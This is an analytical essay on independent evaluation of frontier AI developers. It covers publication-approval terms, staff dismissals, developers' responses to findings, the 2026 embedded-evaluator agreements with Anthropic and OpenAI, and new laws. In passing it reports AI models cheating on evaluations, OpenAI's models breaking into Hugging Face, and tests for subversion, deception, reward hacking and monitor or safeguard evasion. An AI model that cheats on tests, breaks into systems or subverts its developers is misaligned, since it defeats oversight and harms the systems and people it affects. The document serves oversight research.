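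OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for confidentiality is reasonable, but reviewing for accuracy is harder to do fairly, because the evaluator and the developer may disagree about whether a result is accurate. For instance, they could disagree about which successes in METR's test of GPT-5.4 counted as cheating. Advance review would let the developer argue its case without letting it decide who was right.

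The rule on snapshots could keep some results confidential long after a launch. Evaluators often test early versions of a model, or helpful-only versions that the public never gets. If OpenAI decided a model was too dangerous to release, the model would stay non-public, so the evaluator would need written permission to explain why it was dangerous.

OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing these terms, which developers and evaluators usually keep confidential. It has also approved substantial reports, including METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on the o1 model and Irregular's on GPT-5. But readers can't tell from the approved reports whether OpenAI refused any others or what evaluators removed to get approval.

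The terms fit the earlier prediction that developers would move their remaining control to publication and would ask for the most control where they gave the deepest access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from early 2026 is a clear exception. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for the report and let METR publish it without their approval. Developers can evidently do without approval rights when they want to. The agreements that OpenAI signed with embedded evaluators in November 2026 include their own clauses on redaction and attestation.

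### Employees who talk to evaluators

Even an evaluator with full editorial control can publish only what it finds out, and some of that comes from the developer's staff. Engineers know which monitors are unreliable and which written procedures everyone ignores. But Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators cannot see them.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details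 and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

The link to METR comes from one of the researchers. Each of them has given a different account of the reason:

- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
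- Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation and on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

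On 8 October they published a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three of the company's oversight and advisory bodies. They denied leaking to the news site The Information or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They wrote that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and that people could not know what was allowed if conduct that was normal last month was now grounds for dismissal. They feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators less access.

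OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It also denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The researchers have an interest in their version being believed, and a company may have good reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case. Wang's account of the email has little to do with evaluators, so the three cases may not have a single explanation. OpenAI could have fired Korbak because he broke its rules, and a contact who passes on whatever he likes would be a security problem.

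But the effect on other employees depends mostly on what they believe happened. Suppose five people at a developer know about a weakness, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If nervousness reduces each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 41%. The developer has not changed the report, and the evaluator may never realise that anything is missing. Nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious, though the researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

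An employee also takes a bigger risk than the evaluator, because the employee may lose a career over a breach of confidentiality that might lose the evaluator a client. The developer could reduce this risk by writing down what the employee may share, who settles doubtful cases and how quickly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni ask for well-defined procedures like these, and OpenAI should want them too if its complaint is that people ignored the rules. Charnock and colleagues also want agreements to preserve whistleblowing rights and protect evaluators from legal action over good-faith work.

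Evaluators can protect their sources by interviewing many people, so that managers cannot easily tell who mentioned a problem. They can also look for a document or test result that supports what an employee told them, and cite that instead. Korbak was harder to protect because everyone knew he was the contact.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

DeAngelo's formula does not cover what happens after a flaw is reported. A flaw may still be there a year after an evaluator publishes it, and a developer may fix one that the public never hears about.

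If d is the chance that an evaluation finds an existing flaw, and a is the chance that the developer fixes a flaw it has learned about, the chance that the evaluation leads to a fix is d × a. With d at 0.8 and a at 0.5, 40% of flaws get fixed this way. The chance of publication, r, is not in the formula because the evaluator tells the developer privately in any case. Publication can still raise a, since a developer that ignores a public warning has to explain itself. It also lets customers and governments protect themselves while the flaw remains.

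The best evidence on what developers do next is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated from March 2023 to August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

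They then looked for a public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly connected it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

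The 86% may overstate the share of findings that developers ignored. A developer may have fixed a flaw without announcing it, announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, or discovered the flaw first. The true share of findings that led to some change could therefore be well above the remaining 14%. The sample also includes work that does not resemble outsourcing, because academics often test public models without any arrangement with the developer, and some may never have contacted it.

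Other problems bias the result in the opposite direction. The study counts announced safeguards whether or not they work. Its sample also contains only public reports. If developers are more willing to approve reports about flaws they have already fixed, public findings will show a higher rate of fixes than withheld ones.

So the study cannot show whether developers act on what evaluators find, but it shows that outsiders usually cannot tell. This is itself a serious weakness, because developers cite outside testing as a reason to trust them. A developer that fixes the problems evaluators find could easily improve its public record by reporting those fixes.

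OpenAI has done this at least once. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the most harm someone could do by retraining the model. It changed its process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest.

A developer may be right to reject a recommendation. The evaluator may have made a mistake, the flaw may be trivial, or the developer may have replaced the model. Requiring developers to follow every recommendation would also shift responsibility for the model to people who do not run it. Requiring them to reply is more reasonable, and would still expose a developer that had no good answer.

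Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee accountable for the developer's reply. The developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress, while the evaluator would list those still outstanding in its reports. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and to a government body if nothing else worked.

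Kalkar and colleagues go further and would require a company to document what it had done and why, and to send this to both the evaluator and the body that approves evaluators. That body would already have the full report, including the confidential parts, so the company could not hide an unfixed flaw from everyone by leaving it out of the public version. The evaluator would then test the model again and check that the fix had not broken something else.

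## The embedded-evaluator agreements of 2026, clause by clause

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did so in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". By then details of the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the public, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the accord as a pledge to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A developer could presumably meet that pledge with a week of remote testing. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, calls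 the accord's approach dangerous.

The agreements that followed are more informative than the promises because their drafters had to decide who could enter the building, what they could access and what they could publish.

### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's first agreement looks much like ordinary outsourcing. Anthropic announced it in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

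Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. This is candid but a little odd, since a company that can find $1 billion could put some of it into a pool, although there is nobody to run one.

In October Anthropic said that to be independent, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture works for businesses and governments in many industries, so losing Anthropic as a client would hurt it much less than it would hurt a specialist with three clients. But it may be open to the kind of pressure DeAngelo described, because it plans to spend heavily at the start on skills that few companies now buy, though some of its other clients may eventually want their own AI systems tested. Accenture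 also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a general interest in their believing that AI is safe.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff now have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic. They have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). However, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

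Anthropic gives a sensible reason for this design. It can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. METR can read this material and tell the public what it concludes.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, so it easily passes the financial part of Anthropic's test. Operational independence is harder to achieve because the evaluators work in Anthropic's office on Anthropic's computers, and the company could end the arrangement by switching off six accounts.

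There is already some evidence about the right to publish. METR has released an assessment of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October 2026. NPR reports that the findings raised concern that the leading companies were getting close to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously, and that some people called for new regulation. A company trying to avoid regulation would hardly have chosen that result. But an investor might see the report as good news, so it tests METR's freedom less than a report on a serious unfixed flaw would.

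Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### OpenAI's four pilots

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published on 22 September. OpenAI distinguishes a safety claim from a safety case. A safety claim is a specific, empirically testable statement about a model, together with the statement's assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

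OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases. They would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants assessors to test whether its safeguards can be bypassed.

A developer that writes its own safety claims can leave out an awkward risk, and an assessor who only checks the claims might never notice. OpenAI says it wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and look for risks it has missed. To do that, they need access to more than the evidence for the claims.

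The agreements came on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover four quite different jobs:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to test four claims about subversion, which closely match the list it had published itself. It plans one public report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. It wants to know how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
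- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, which can teach it to cheat. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

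Apollo's pilot is large by the standards of earlier embedded work. Six people for four months is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks for METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring in March. The four claims are so close to Apollo's own that OpenAI doesn't seem to have imposed an easier set.

Goodfire's job is the closest of the four to supplementation, in which a developer hires skills it lacks. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire might get another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic's rule against evaluators owning equity in a developer wouldn't cover the possibility of a developer buying its evaluator.

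### The terms side by side

OpenAI has protocols for embedded assessments that cover secure premises, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The table says "standard protocols" where no more specific term is public. A dash marks a point that remains unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
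|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff selection** | — | Standard protocols | OpenAI approves each person | Standard protocols | Standard protocols |
| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety-case documents | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Model internals |
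| **Payment** | No fee; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee is unclear | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and workspace | No fee | — |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Standard protocols | Standard protocols |
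| **Use of what employees say** | Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to speak directly to staff | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence | Standard protocols | Standard protocols | Standard protocols |
| **Escalation** | — | Standard protocols | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | Standard protocols | Standard protocols |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest published account of an evaluator's terms. Transluce staff first raise any disagreement about access or redactions with their OpenAI contact. They can then take it to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can approach the committee directly if necessary.

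This gives the contact two roles that Feeny and Willcocks would keep separate, so it would be better to send redaction disputes to someone else from the start.

The committee is a better place to take a serious dispute. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, it oversees model launches together with the full board and can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns. It will also get Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee may be independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of OpenAI, and Transluce describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

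### Attestation

Apollo can't publish anything it learns by talking to OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an official statement.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for part of a training run. Apollo would first look for logs that confirmed this, and could then report what they showed, subject to any redactions. If there were no such logs, it would ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but couldn't report what the engineer had said.

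The rule has a reasonable purpose. Engineers can be wrong, and a remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public accusation. It is also easier to hold a company to an official statement than to an anonymous quote from an employee. Any careful evaluator would look for confirmation anyway.

OpenAI provides the confirmation, which is a problem because it lets OpenAI decide whether a statement can appear when Apollo has no independent evidence. Apollo is least likely to find that evidence for things employees know but never write down, which is much of what they know. Asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked, and managers may be able to guess who. Employees who remember the autumn dismissals may prefer not to be the source.

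The right to report refusals reduces OpenAI's advantage. If OpenAI refused to attest to 10% of reassuring statements and 70% of worrying ones, a worrying statement would be seven times as likely to be refused. Readers who understood this would become suspicious whenever OpenAI refused, so OpenAI would have a reason to attest to some embarrassing facts. The right works less well if Apollo can't indicate what a refused statement was about, because readers then can't tell whether it concerned an important safeguard or something trivial.

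### Saying what the developer refused

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has similar "meta-transparency" rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and it treats these rights as essential to the pilot.

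The clauses on listing refused requests may be the most valuable in OpenAI's agreements, because the list helps readers judge how much to trust a clean report. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse, since the company would have to explain why nobody could see the requested records.

The clauses also clearly improve on earlier practice. OpenAI's 2025 terms for outside testers treated the agreement itself as confidential, and Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract barred it from revealing who had paid. Transluce, by contrast, has published its main conditions before starting work and will document them using the AI Evaluator Forum's standard.

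But evaluators can only report being refused things they asked for. An outsider who has never heard of a database won't request it, so it won't appear on the list of refusals. Employees could tell the evaluator about it, which is one reason restrictions on conversations matter even if the evaluator has plenty of documents.

Disclosing a refusal also doesn't reveal the reason for it. OpenAI might refuse a request because the records are damaging, because they contain a customer's data, or because nobody has time to collect them during a six-week pilot. Transluce's explanation of how the refusal affected its conclusions should help readers judge how much the refusal matters. Being denied a fifth set of transcripts that resembled the first four matters far less than being denied the only evaluation of a particular kind of deception.

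### Control over staff, premises and scope

OpenAI's pilots fit the prediction that developers who lose control of an evaluator's methods will control inputs instead. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within a single training run and agreed limits on access. Transluce can use some of its own tests, but only on models OpenAI makes available. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and provides their workspace and devices.

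Security explains most of these controls equally well. A company has good reason to check who people are before letting them read the raw reasoning of an unreleased model. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflict of interest. It could properly use the last ground to reject somebody with shares in a competitor, but it could also use it to reject a known critic. The screening would be easier to trust if Transluce reported how many people OpenAI had rejected and on which grounds.

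Cooling-off periods would protect OpenAI's secrets if they covered jobs at competitors, and the evaluator's independence if they covered jobs at OpenAI.

Security is a weaker explanation for the narrow scope. Once METR's staff have clearance and are reading the records of OpenAI's largest training run, letting them read those of a smaller one adds little risk. A simpler explanation is that these are pilots. Each extra system takes time from the engineers who have to explain it, and OpenAI may want to see how the first few weeks go. That explanation will be less convincing if the scope is still this narrow in a year. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details.

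Anthropic fits the prediction less well. It controls the office and the computers, but if METR can see almost everything the internal risk-assessment team sees, Anthropic has given up a lot of its control over scope.

### Control over publication

The new agreements fit the prediction about inputs better than the prediction that developers would move their remaining control to publication, especially where access was deepest. OpenAI's 2025 terms required testers to get written approval before publishing. Under the new agreements, Apollo and Transluce get deeper access, and OpenAI can request redactions. Anthropic has given METR the deepest access and has no veto over publication. At both companies, control over publication seems to have loosened as access grew.

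A few clauses, however, restrict the evaluator. The strictest bans Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public cannot learn about any flaws in that model from its report.

OpenAI has a security reason to restrict some disclosure, because details of an unreleased model could help competitors. But Transluce couldn't state that the model had deceived its testers, even if it left out the technical details. This is a serious gap, given the risks of internal use. OpenAI could protect its secrets with a rule that withheld technical details but allowed a short description of any serious danger. As things stand, the Safety and Security Committee will see the results and can act on them, but outsiders will have to take its response on trust.

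The agreements also differ on redaction. Transluce's allows redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which describes nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Apollo's is safer, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because it dislikes a finding. But OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to take Apollo's word for it. Both evaluators can explain how redactions affected their reports.

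OpenAI's September principles would also give developers time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly allow this time because publishing an unfixed vulnerability can help attackers. That reason applies to a flaw in a safeguard, but less to a finding that training rewards deception, since attackers could do little with it. A fixed deadline would give the developer time to repair a safeguard without letting it delay a finding about training for long.

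### Whether trusted evaluators get more

Developers seem to give embedded access to organisations they already know. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the past year and had recently tested OpenAI's monitors. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, and on how models behave when they detect that they are being evaluated. There are also personal ties. According to Korbak and colleagues, Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo.

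This fits the prediction that trusted evaluators get more access, but it would also happen if developers only wanted competent ones. Few organisations can assess a frontier training run, and most of those few have worked with a frontier developer before. Checking a new evaluator takes time, so developers also have a security reason to start with familiar ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI both invited METR in after it had reported unwelcome findings about them. This doesn't fit the more worrying part of the prediction, that developers would prefer evaluators that cause no trouble. Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but five weeks after their letter OpenAI announced a new agreement with it.

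METR may be a special case, because leaving out the best-known evaluator after Altman's public promise would have looked bad. A small organisation that had published the same criticisms might not have been invited back. Outsiders can't check this, because developers don't publish lists of the evaluators they decided against.

### Work for an internal audience

Goodfire's pilot with OpenAI is the best evidence for the prediction that developers will favour work with a mainly internal audience. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, the white-box work that Apollo has long wanted outside evaluators to do. Of the pilots, this one most clearly involves such access, and it mainly serves OpenAI's staff. The reason may simply be that Goodfire specialises in looking inside models. The evidence would be stronger if Apollo or METR asked for the same access and OpenAI refused.

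Transluce's contract restricts its work on internal-only models to an internal audience. The committee receives all of Transluce's findings, and the public will get a report covering only released models.

The rest of the evidence goes against the prediction. Apollo has committed itself to two public reports, Transluce will publish one, and METR publishes its assessments of Anthropic. If OpenAI had wanted only private advice, it could have hired only Goodfire. But public announcements are a poor sample, because developers have much more reason to announce an agreement that will produce a public report than one that won't. Purely private work may therefore be much more common than it looks.

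### Is this what an employee can see?

Altman promised "employee-like access", but most observers don't think OpenAI has delivered it. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily brought in credible evaluators, but notes that it presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

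Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Nobody had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. This probably makes Apollo less likely to hear about weaknesses. In the earlier example, five employees each had a 30% chance of mentioning a weakness. If only two of them are on the list, and the chance falls to 10% for each of the other three because they are less willing to talk when OpenAI will know, Apollo's chance of hearing about the weakness falls from 83%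 to 64%.

A list helps protect secrets, because an engineer from an unrelated project might reveal plans that have nothing to do with safety. But the evaluators have already promised to keep OpenAI's secrets and will submit their reports for redaction. OpenAI could deal with most of the remaining risk by telling employees which subjects to avoid.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and the attestation process gives them a way to use what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, OpenAI describes this as access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending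 on what each evaluation needs.

That may well be accurate, but it isn't what Altman promised, since an employee doesn't normally need her employer's permission to talk to a colleague. But employees at a secretive company don't see everything either, and "employee-like" is vague unless the role is specified, because a recruiter and a safety researcher can presumably open very different files. Comparing METR's access with that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team is more useful because it gives METR something specific to check.

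Apollo Research is in the most awkward position because it argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, then agreed two months later to a pilot that, by its own account, doesn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. There are decent reasons to agree to the pilot. Apollo will learn how to work inside a developer, it may be able to negotiate better terms next time, and OpenAI might otherwise have picked a less critical evaluator.

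By early December Apollo was complaining publicly that its access was too narrow, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

Narrow access is a particular problem for the claims Apollo has to test. One is that no model tried to subvert its developers during internal use. A single example would disprove this, but Apollo can't confirm it without seeing most of that use. If models had made five such attempts and Apollo could read a random tenth of the transcripts, it would have a 59% chance of seeing none of them (0.9⁵). Its reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, and under these terms that list may be more informative than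 the findings.

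## Standards and laws that limit the developer's choice

OpenAI decided how much access Apollo had, so Apollo could complain that its access was narrow but couldn't widen it. In ordinary outsourcing, nobody would object to a client deciding what its contractor sees. In evaluation, the general remedy is to take some decisions away from the client. Anderljung and colleagues identified four such decisions: selection and pay, scope and methods, access, and the use of results. These can be given to different parties. Evaluators can agree on minimum terms and refuse work that doesn't meet them. Governments can set terms by law, or hand decisions to a regulator or a licensed body.

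### Terms that evaluators set themselves

If only one evaluator refuses bad terms, it may lose the job to a less demanding rival. If all the competent evaluators refuse, the developer has to offer better terms or go without a competent evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs according to Transluce's *Governance*, is the group best placed to organise a joint refusal. In December 2025 the Forum issued AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their reports.

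Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in it. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

The Forum went further in an open letter on 18 September 2026, six days after Altman promised "employee-like access". More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its main conditions are these:

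- Developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, or have other significant business with it.
- The evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings, and its funding should be secure enough to survive an unflattering report.
- The evaluator should keep full editorial control. The developer may ask for redactions only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
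- The evaluator should be open about its methods, its findings, its access and the terms of the evaluation.
- Its access should match that of the developer's own senior risk assessors, and should include candid one-to-one conversations with staff.
- The developer should not retaliate, in court or otherwise, against reasonable methods or unwelcome conclusions.

A developer could meet all these conditions and still choose its own evaluator and pay it a flat fee. But the signatories want developers to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints, which would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly evaluator.

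OpenAI's November agreements were an early test of the letter. Transluce's chief executive had signed it, in a personal capacity like the other signatories. Two months later, Transluce accepted narrower access and broader redactions than the letter calls for, although its terms on pay and disclosure matched. A voluntary standard does little when the evaluators who support it would rather accept an imperfect pilot than have none.

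Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that AEF-1's employment question misses anyone who left a developer last month or is discussing a job there. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was a truthful "No". METR apparently disclosed the talks itself, though the checklist didn't require it.

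This gap would be easy to close with a rule like that of the scientific journal PNAS, which asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. Evaluators would only have to disclose such interests, so a small field wouldn't lose people who used to work for developers.

AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let the work continue. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

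Disclosure does little to weaken evaluators' incentive to be invited back, and the Forum can't remove that incentive while developers issue the invitations. Its members may also be too close to the industry to want to remove it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many of the Forum's twelve member organisations as closely tied to AI companies and to charities linked to effective altruism.

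### Europe's rule

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks (harms on a very large scale). Developers can show that they comply by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, as well as doing their own tests. The Code makes exceptions for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, and for a developer that searched early and found nobody qualified. Signatories must also document external evaluations in their reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

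The developer still chooses the evaluator, so it matters who counts as qualified and independent. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, is still working that out. It called for experts in June 2026, and 19 organisations discussed its proposal at a workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

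Taken literally, "financial influence" might include any fee from the developer. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views are open to change, so it may still allow some fees.

If the AI Office adds up an evaluator's scores, great skill can make up for a lack of independence. For example, an evaluator with a 90% chance of finding a flaw and a 10% chance of reporting it would get the same total as one with a 50% chance of each, but would find and report 9% of flaws rather than 25%. Requiring a minimum score for each quality would prevent a high score on one from making up for a very low score on the other.

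The Commission has a stronger power, which is to appoint its own experts to evaluate a model regardless of the developer's choice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) expressly excludes this separate process from the workshop. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that would give the Commission access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's own employees can reach. That would be deeper access than any of OpenAI's assessors has. Occasional official investigations can't replace routine evaluation, but the possibility of one may discourage developers from commissioning a weak test.

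Few other governments have written rules of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions relied on self-assessment, while 30 allowed for an independent third party. The independent checks mostly came from existing rules on banking and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year.

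### American states and Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 (2025) relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that government bodies can then check the developers' claims.

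Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. But Kalkar and colleagues found that the law doesn't specify who would approve the auditors, so developers will presumably choose their own. Whether developers can also pay them will depend on how Illinois interprets "financially independent".

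Under California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, a state agency will designate evaluators that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Evaluators must have this designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for the $400,000 of computing that outsiders used to investigate its break-in to Hugging Face. The agency will have to decide whether an evaluator is independent if it takes no fee but can't do the work without the developer's credits.

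A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with California by 2029. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five approved evaluators. Companies that pass can use the result to support their defence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to volunteer and to look for an easy test.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER AI Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Members of both parties introduced it in July 2026. It would require the largest frontier developers to have organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. As of October, it had not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

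The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would also require assessments twice a year and make CAISI the main licensing body. It would override some state AI laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Some protection is sensible because a developer could otherwise ruin a small evaluator in court, but the draft would also protect evaluators that were merely careless.

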